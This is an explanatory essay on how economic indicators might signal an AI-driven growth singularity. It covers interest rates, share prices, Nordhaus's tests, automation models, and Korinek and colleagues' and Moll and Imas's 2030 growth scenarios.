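Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model of such an economy. When growth in the model rises from 2% to 11%, the safe interest rate falls to near zero, and the extra return investors get on shares rises from 6% to over 20%. The abstract appears in the Marginal Revolution blog post *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

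Nordhaus's statement is half right in this model. The safe rate approaches zero, but the total return on shares exceeds 20%, so capital as a whole earns more than before. Low bond yields could therefore coexist with widespread expectations of fast growth.

Andrews and Farboodi discuss two other ways good AI news could lower yields. Wealthy households save a larger share of their income, so if AI makes them richer, they have more money to invest in bonds. Faster growth would also make it easier for the US government to repay its debt, which could make its bonds safer.

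Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron propose the government-debt explanation. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, their post in the newsletter The Two Cents, questions whether falling yields are bad news for AI optimists. If their explanation is right, the price of insurance against a US default should fall around the releases. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern of such falls, which weakens the explanation without ruling it out.

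Growth may also consist of new goods rather than more of the existing ones. The Marginal Revolution post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to the simple argument on the grounds that economic growth "is not really one thing". Someone who expects a treatment that slows ageing to go on sale in 20 years may save for it, however rich they expect to be. In the Ramsey rule, this amounts to a lower θ, because an extra dollar keeps more of its value if there are better things to buy with it.

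### Mistaken investors and other influences on rates

Investors may be wrong, and those who are right may be unable to correct the price. Someone who expects a singularity can borrow long-term bonds, sell them and hope to buy them back later at a lower price. In the earlier example, a bond that pays $100 in 30 years costs $41 if nobody expects a singularity and $25 if investors see a 50% chance of one. The bet pays off as soon as other investors change their minds, which may be long before growth accelerates. But if they take 15 years, whoever made the bet has to finance it until then and may run out of money first. A bet on extinction is even less attractive, because it pays only if others become afraid early enough for the winner to spend the money.

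Rates can also rise when nobody expects a singularity. Heavy government borrowing and the AI investment boom both increase competition for savings. Companies that borrow to build data centres can push up interest rates even if the data centres never make a profit. Andrews and Farboodi point out that good news about productivity should normally raise rates too, since it gives companies a reason to invest more. The yields in their study fell, so something else must have outweighed this effect.

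Companies' spending may imply different beliefs about growth than bond yields do. Andrews and Farboodi cite Wachter and Wachter, who argue that AI spending by the largest US technology companies, together with industry forecasts, implies high expected growth, though with great uncertainty. But a company can also spend heavily because it expects to win customers from its rivals, so what the spending implies depends on the model used to interpret it.

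### Why share prices are a weaker test

Faster growth raises a company's future profits, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them. These effects push the share price in opposite directions, so soaring prices for AI shares don't necessarily show that investors expect fast growth.

Suppose a company will pay out $1 per share next year and its payouts then grow as fast as the economy. Ignoring risk, the share is worth $1/(r − g). Substituting the Ramsey rule for r gives

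share price = $1 / [time preference + (θ − 1) × growth].

With a time preference of 1% and θ at 1, the share is worth $100 whether the economy grows by 2% or by 20%, because the higher interest rate cancels out the faster growth in dividends. With θ at 2, the same increase in growth cuts the share's value from $33 to less than $5. Faster growth makes the share more valuable only if θ is below 1, but it raises interest rates in all three cases.

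Chow and colleagues reach the same conclusion about growth and add that fear of extinction would lower share prices. An observer would therefore need to know θ, and how investors weigh growth against extinction, before concluding anything about either from a change in share prices.

The shares of AI companies are even harder to interpret, because their value depends on how these companies divide profits with everyone else. If an AI company takes $10 billion of yearly profit from other software companies, its shares rise even though the economy hasn't grown. If competition forced AI companies to pass the gains from AI on to customers, growth could accelerate while their share prices stayed flat.

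*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) suggests comparing the prices of different assets. If investors expected transformative AI, assets that AI could replace should become cheaper, while AI assets and their complements should become more expensive. Such a split would show which companies investors expect to benefit, but it could also appear if AI disrupted only a few industries.

People may also buy AI shares as insurance. A programmer who fears losing work to AI can buy shares in the companies that would profit, and may pay a high price for that protection. Andrews and Farboodi mention this as one reason AI progress could raise share prices, and it can apply even if investors don't expect the economy as a whole to grow faster.

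They also applied their method to the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and to Nvidia, whose chips several of the AI companies use. Neither moved differently around the releases than around random dates, apart from brief deviations early in the window. Opposing effects may have cancelled out, or investors may already have expected the new models to increase chip sales.

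## How much warning the tests could give

Two of the seven tests, capital's share of income and information capital's share of the capital stock, came out positive in 2015. Both implied that the singularity was roughly a century away. The table compares the original results with the latest readings and adds the two candidate tests that were not on Nordhaus's list. The delay is the time between the end of a period and the first published figure for it.

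| Test | Result in 2015 | Latest reading | Delay | Main false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | Negative | σ of about 1.17 for 1990–2013, not clearly above one | One to two months | New products gain users for reasons other than price |
| Productivity growth | Negative | 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, equal to the average since 1947 | One to two months | Staff and machines work harder in a boom |
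| Capital's share of income | Positive | About 47%, the highest since 1947 | One to two months | Prices rise faster than pay |
| Prices of capital goods | Negative | New capital goods up 3.6% a year in 2021–2025 | One to two months | Wages rise for other reasons |
| Capital-output ratio | Negative | Probably rising steeply for computers, unclear for all capital | Up to a year | Companies overestimate future demand |
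| Weight of information capital | Positive | Intellectual property at 7.7% of private assets in 2024, up from 6.5% in 2012 | Up to a year | A technology boom like that of the late 1990s |
| Wage growth | Negative | Real hourly pay up 1.0% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 | One to two months | Pay catches up after a bout of inflation |
| AI prices and spending | Not included | Prices down 40% to 98% a year, short-run elasticity near one | Days to two months | Better models attract new users |
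| Interest rates | Not included | Yields fell around AI model releases in 2022–2025 | None | Governments borrow more |

The tests overlap, so the tally makes the evidence look broader than it is. The change in labour's share can be calculated from the growth of output per hour and of pay relative to output prices, so the tests of productivity, wages and capital's share contain only two separate pieces of information. The price of capital relative to wages also depends partly on wages.

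### Failed predictions or a failed model

The economist Robin Hanson, in his blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, took the results as evidence against the model itself. He counted only the six supply-side predictions and found that four had the wrong sign. He added that the best estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital are below one. Other models of a singularity are possible, so he asked whether anyone could find a simple one that fits the data better.

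His objection limits how far a negative result should lower the estimated chance of a singularity. Suppose an observer puts the chance of one within a few decades at 10%, with half of that coming from the gradual substitution that Nordhaus describes and half from mechanisms that give no early signs. Even if negative tests ruled out gradual substitution completely, the observer's estimate would fall only to about 5%.

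Commenters in the online thread *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* disagreed about how much weight the tests deserve. One said that productivity is not accelerating and that the trends in capital and information technology allow a singularity only after a century or more. The commenter would put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%, based on economic arguments like these.

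Another objection in the thread is that the tests use a fairly small amount of short-term data and a model with many theoretical assumptions. The alternative under discussion was David Roodman's projection, which extrapolates the long-run growth of world output without specifying what drives it. One commenter argued that stagnation, like acceleration, tends to persist, so the slow growth of recent decades should push back the date in such a projection by at least 20 to 40 years.

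### How long a rising capital share takes

Even if the model is right, its clearest signal develops slowly. Under the share formula with σ at 1.25, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share grows a fifth as fast as effective capital per worker. If labour is constant and effective capital (AK) grows by 13% a year, 10% from better quality and 3% from greater quantity, the ratio grows by 2.6% a year.

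If capital starts with 40% of income, its share rises by only about 0.6 percentage points a year at first. For the share to reach 80%, the ratio of capital income to labor income has to rise sixfold, which takes roughly 70 years.

If quality improved by 50% a year instead, effective capital would grow by 53% a year and the share would reach 80% in about 17 years. Both results assume continuous compounding. With annual compounding, where effective capital grows from 100 to 153 over a full year, the share would take 21 years to reach 80%.

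Output growth can pass 20% long before capital's share reaches 80%, so these waits do not show how much warning the tests would give. If labour is constant, the growth rate of output equals capital's share times the growth rate of effective capital. If effective capital grows by 53% and capital's share is 40%, output grows by 21% in the first year. The 80% mark applies to Nordhaus's simulation, where effective capital is growing by 25% when output growth passes 20%.

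Such a sudden start would require warehouses to improve as fast as computers. Suppose instead that only information capital grows, by 53% a year, that it initially earns 5% of income, and that all other inputs stay constant. Output then grows by 2.7% in the first year. After ten years, information capital earns 13% of income and output grows by 7% a year. Growth passes 20% after 23 years, when information capital earns 38% of income. The acceleration would be obvious more than a decade before growth reached 20%, but mainly because growth would already be unprecedented for rich countries.

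An observer would also need time to tell a trend from chance. If ordinary events push capital's share up or down by about one point from year to year, a trend of 0.6 points a year would take five or six years to stand out. A trend of 2.5 points a year, the initial rate in the faster case for all capital, would take about three years. The wait would be longer in practice, because a recession or an oil shock usually affects several years in a row.

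### Why straight lines mislead

A straight-line forecast is good only if nothing changes. Suppose effective capital has grown by 13% a year for ten years and capital's share has risen from 40% to 46%. Extending that rise in a straight line gives a share of 80% after another 53 years. The table shows how long reaching 80% would take under the share formula if something changed after the first ten years.

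| Change after ten years | Further years until capital's share reaches 80% |
|---|---|
| None | 59 |
| σ rises from 1.25 to 2 | 24 |
| Effective capital grows by 53% a year instead of 13% | 14 |
| Both | 6 |

All four futures have the same first ten years, so no statistical method applied to the share alone could tell them apart. The economist would need separate evidence about how fast capital is improving or how easily it replaces workers.

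The early data can even be misleading. If σ had been 0.9 during those ten years, capital's share would have fallen to about 37%, which would look like evidence of stagnation. If σ later rose above one, the trend would reverse, with no sign of the change in the earlier share data.

### Tasks that remain bottlenecks until late

Many recent models divide the economy into tasks instead of treating capital and labour as two blocks. Machines and people may be perfect substitutes within a task, such as checking an invoice, even though the tasks complement each other. For example, a restaurant with a robot cook still needs someone to clear the tables.

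*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets the elasticity of substitution across tasks at 0.5. It reports that Charles Jones and Chris Tonetti assume a lower value, based on evidence about the elasticity between capital and labour. The lower the elasticity across tasks, the more the tasks still done by humans hold back the whole economy.

A limiting case shows what this does to the tests. Suppose machines perform a fraction f of all tasks at almost no cost, people perform the rest, and the elasticity across tasks is 0.5. Output per worker is then proportional to

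1/(1 − f)².

Automating half of all tasks raises output per worker fourfold, and automating 90% raises it a hundredfold. If engineers automate one percentage point of all tasks each year, output per worker grows at 2%/(1 − f) a year:

| Tasks automated | Year | Growth of output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2% |
| 50% | 50 | 4% |
| 80% | 80 | 10% |
| 90% | 90 | 20% |

Growth takes 50 years to rise from 2% to 4%, but only ten to rise from 10% to 20%. Capital's share stays near zero the whole time, because people spend almost nothing on tasks that machines do for free. The capital-share test would therefore be negative even as growth passed 20%. Real machines cost money, so the actual share would lie in between. Still, this case shows that a singularity doesn't require an early rise in capital's share.

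*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) reaches a related result through a different mechanism. In its model, AI needs data about each task, and companies produce that data as a by-product of their work. More data makes machines better at tasks they already perform and lets them take over others, which produces more data. When companies can also accumulate capital, output grows explosively within a finite time, even if labour and capital are never good substitutes in the economy as a whole.

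Farboodi and colleagues contrast this with Nordhaus's supply-side singularity. Several of his tests could mislead in the economy they model. An elasticity below one would not rule out an explosion there. Long-run wages would stagnate instead of accelerating, because people lose tasks as fast as better machines raise the value of the remaining work.

The model also allows a core of data-rich industries to automate quickly while labour still dominates the rest of the economy, because little of the core's data helps elsewhere. National averages would then look ordinary. If data accumulates but capital does not, the share of tasks that people perform shrinks ever more slowly, so some work stays with people for a long time.

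### AI that replaces whole workers

The elasticity of substitution (σ) could change abruptly. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that people and machines will switch from complements to substitutes once AI can perform every essential task in production and research. Growth would then depend on how fast companies can build computers and robots, and could approach the growth rate of computing power, which they put at 20–30% a year. The paper assumes that energy and other inputs do not become bottlenecks. Estimates of σ from earlier decades would be a poor guide to the economy after the switch.

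Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculate how cheap AI would have to be. They define explosive growth as growth above 30% a year and add digital workers to human ones in an ordinary production function, with constant technology and a labour share of 70%. Growth exceeds 30% if the hardware for one digital worker costs less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7),

where s is the fraction of output that the economy saves. At a saving rate of 20%, the limit is about $15,000.

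They put the actual cost at about $15,000 as well, assuming AI software could match the efficiency of the human brain. This figure depends on a rough guess at how much computing a brain does. If the brain does ten times more than that, a digital worker would cost $150,000, and no feasible saving rate would produce 30% growth at constant hardware prices.

A digital workforce could appear in national statistics with almost no warning. In early 2026, US companies invested in information equipment and software at a rate of about $1.56 trillion a year. At $15,000 each, they could buy about 104 million digital workers in a year with that money, compared with a human labour force of 165 million. In the production function that Erdil and Besiroglu use, people's share of income would drop from 70% to 43% within that year. But chip factories could not fill such orders without prices rising, so the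 change would take longer. The first sign might be a rise in computer prices, which would make the price test misleading.

Erdil and Besiroglu also describe a model that Hanson published in 2001. In this model, AI is at first so expensive that it performs only the tasks where it has the greatest advantage, but it later takes over most jobs. The economy grows about 4.3% a year before the transition and on the order of 40% a year afterward, which is the rate at which the model assumes computing improves.

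"Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments" weighs nine counterarguments, including regulation, scarce land and energy, and slow automation, and puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. It cautions against confidence in that figure because the estimate relies on applying growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

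### Automated research

If AI could replace researchers as well, growth could accelerate through new ideas. In the model by Erdil and Besiroglu, output depends on technology and on capital, which now includes AI workers. Doubling capital raises output by a factor of 2^β. Research has diminishing returns, which they summarise in one number, r: in the long run, a 1% increase in research input raises the level of technology by r%. Growth keeps accelerating if

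r + β > 1.

With an r of 0.32, taken from earlier research on US productivity, the condition holds whenever β exceeds 0.68, so neither research nor production needs increasing returns on its own. More output funds more research, and the resulting technology raises output again.

Income shares would give little warning that AI was replacing researchers. If researchers earn 2% of national income, replacing all of them would lower labour's share by at most two percentage points, about as much as it fell in the year to mid-2026. Any later acceleration should show up in productivity growth, but only after companies had put the new ideas to use.

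Korinek and colleagues find a much smaller effect. In their most extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because research still depends on physical tasks that AI can't do. But they look only a few years ahead and leave out some of the feedback between research and automation, so their model can't produce a singularity. They think their estimate is probably a lower bound.

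### Demand for human-made goods

Labour's share could also stay high because people want some things from other people. The economist Philip Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, gives the example of a concert, where human performers are part of what the audience pays for. He describes a consumer whose satisfaction from machine-made goods (K) and human-made goods (L) is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

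Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human-made goods only one, so this consumer has no strong preference for human work. But machines can multiply while the number of workers is limited. With L fixed at one, human-made goods take 9% of spending when K is one, 52% when K is five and 99% when K is ten. Once people have plenty of machine-made goods, extra ones add so little satisfaction that spending on them collapses.

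A high labour share would not hide a singularity in consumption for long, though. If human-made goods account for 99% of spending and their supply is fixed, even a 50% rise in machine-made goods adds only half a percentage point to measured consumption growth. Investment could still grow quickly. Trammell stresses that most growth models exclude this possibility because they assume a fixed relative price between capital and consumer goods, although capital goods could become much easier to automate.

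He doubts that human-made goods will preserve labour's share in the long run. Many other scarce goods, most of them not human-made, will compete for the same spending. Some machine-made goods may remain valuable however abundant they become. And people give up more by spending an evening at a concert if they could be enjoying far better machine-made entertainment. He therefore expects labour's share to fall towards zero eventually, though more slowly than it would otherwise.

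### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues trace how different rates of AI progress would affect the US economy by the start of 2030. They work with the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the AI company Anthropic. They assign no probabilities to their scenarios, which assume that AI can automate or assist cognitive work, such as management and office jobs, but not physical work, and that displaced workers have to search for new jobs.

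| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth, per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Growth of multifactor productivity, per year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Average wage, relative to no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Net return on capital | 6.5% | 6.6% | 7.0% | 8.3% |

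In the extreme scenario, growth and capital's share rise together within about three and a half years. Capital's share rises by about four points a year, nine times as fast as the trend Nordhaus measured. Effective capital per worker would have to grow by about 85% a year to produce this rise with a σ of 1.25 and a fixed set of tasks. The scenario needs much less capital because AI takes over tasks, which directly raises the weight of capital in production.

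The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so no one could tell them apart from early data. The modest scenario might never be visible, because it lowers labour's share by only 0.6 points by 2030, while the actual share fell by 1.7 points in the year to mid-2026. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which presents the scenarios to the public, also describes AI's effect in the modest case as hard to see in macroeconomic data.

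The scenarios also show that labour's share is a more dependable test than the average wage. Korinek and colleagues do not know how quickly the supply of capital responds to higher returns, so they tried several values. In the extreme scenario, labour's share always ends between 41% and 49%, but the average wage ends anywhere from 9% below to 30% above its path without AI. A wage test could therefore be negative even in an economy growing at over 10% a year.

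Interest rates would probably react more than the table suggests. The model doesn't link the return on capital to expected growth, and Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that doing so could raise the return substantially. Under the Ramsey rule, with a time preference of 1% and a θ of 1, growth of 15.4% would imply an interest rate of about 16%, twice the return in the extreme scenario.

According to Anthropic, some economists who reviewed the work considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others felt that the modest one understates effects already visible in the data. More than one reviewer argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

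### The dispute over double-digit growth

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas expect AI capabilities to keep exploding but consider economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they call 4–5% a more reasonable baseline, though they stress that any such figure is uncertain.

They suggest asking how rich people will be in 15 years before choosing a growth rate. An economy that doubles in that time grows by 4.7% a year. One that grows by 16.6% a year is ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30.

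They accept that standard growth theory allows explosive growth, but argue that five conditions would all have to hold:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates.
- Someone buys the additional output, and companies invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research and causes explosive technological progress.

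If the five conditions were independent and each had a 60% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be only 8%. But they are probably related, since AI that can automate research could also automate much other work. The fifth condition may not be necessary, since Erdil and Besiroglu obtain growth above 30% with constant technology if digital workers are cheap enough.

The substitution tests measure something close to the second condition. The evidence so far puts the short-run elasticity of demand for AI near one, which supports neither side.

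Moll and Imas have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. They would probably lose the bet in the extreme scenario. A few years of 5% growth would not settle the argument, because growth rising from 2% to 15% also has to pass through 5%.

### Delays, revisions and earlier indicators

Delays in statistics matter more when the economy changes quickly. In the extreme scenario, a year-old figure for the labour share would be about four percentage points too high, whereas recent revisions have changed the share by up to 0.4 points. Capital stock figures are published last, and the latest ones miss most of the AI investment boom.

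Rapid growth would also make output harder to measure. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth using official statistics, provided that statisticians include new products and collect prices often enough. Moll and Imas add that GDP may not fully capture the benefits of AI.

Since 2025, researchers have proposed broader or earlier indicators. Many measures on the Stanford scoreboard are close to the original tests. Korinek and colleagues instead suggest measuring what drives their scenarios: how many tasks AI can do, how widely companies use it, how much it raises productivity on each task, and how long displaced workers take to find new jobs.

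These drivers would change sooner and by more than the national totals. In mid-2026, AI could affect an estimated 14% of tasks, and people used it for an estimated tenth of those, or 1.4% of all tasks. By 2030, the share of tasks for which people use AI would be about three times as high in the modest scenario, nine times in the substantial one and 21 times in the extreme one. Labour's share of income would fall by only 1%, 6% and 25% of its value in the same three scenarios.

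The starting figures are uncertain, however. Korinek and colleagues estimate AI use partly from a Census Bureau survey in which 18% of companies reported using it in late 2025. They then lower the figure by judgement, because companies that use AI use it for only some of their work. Their evidence on whether AI automates or assists comes from conversations with Anthropic's models. About half of the use on Anthropic's chat website looks like automation, compared with three quarters through its API. A shift between these two groups of customers could look like a change in the whole economy.
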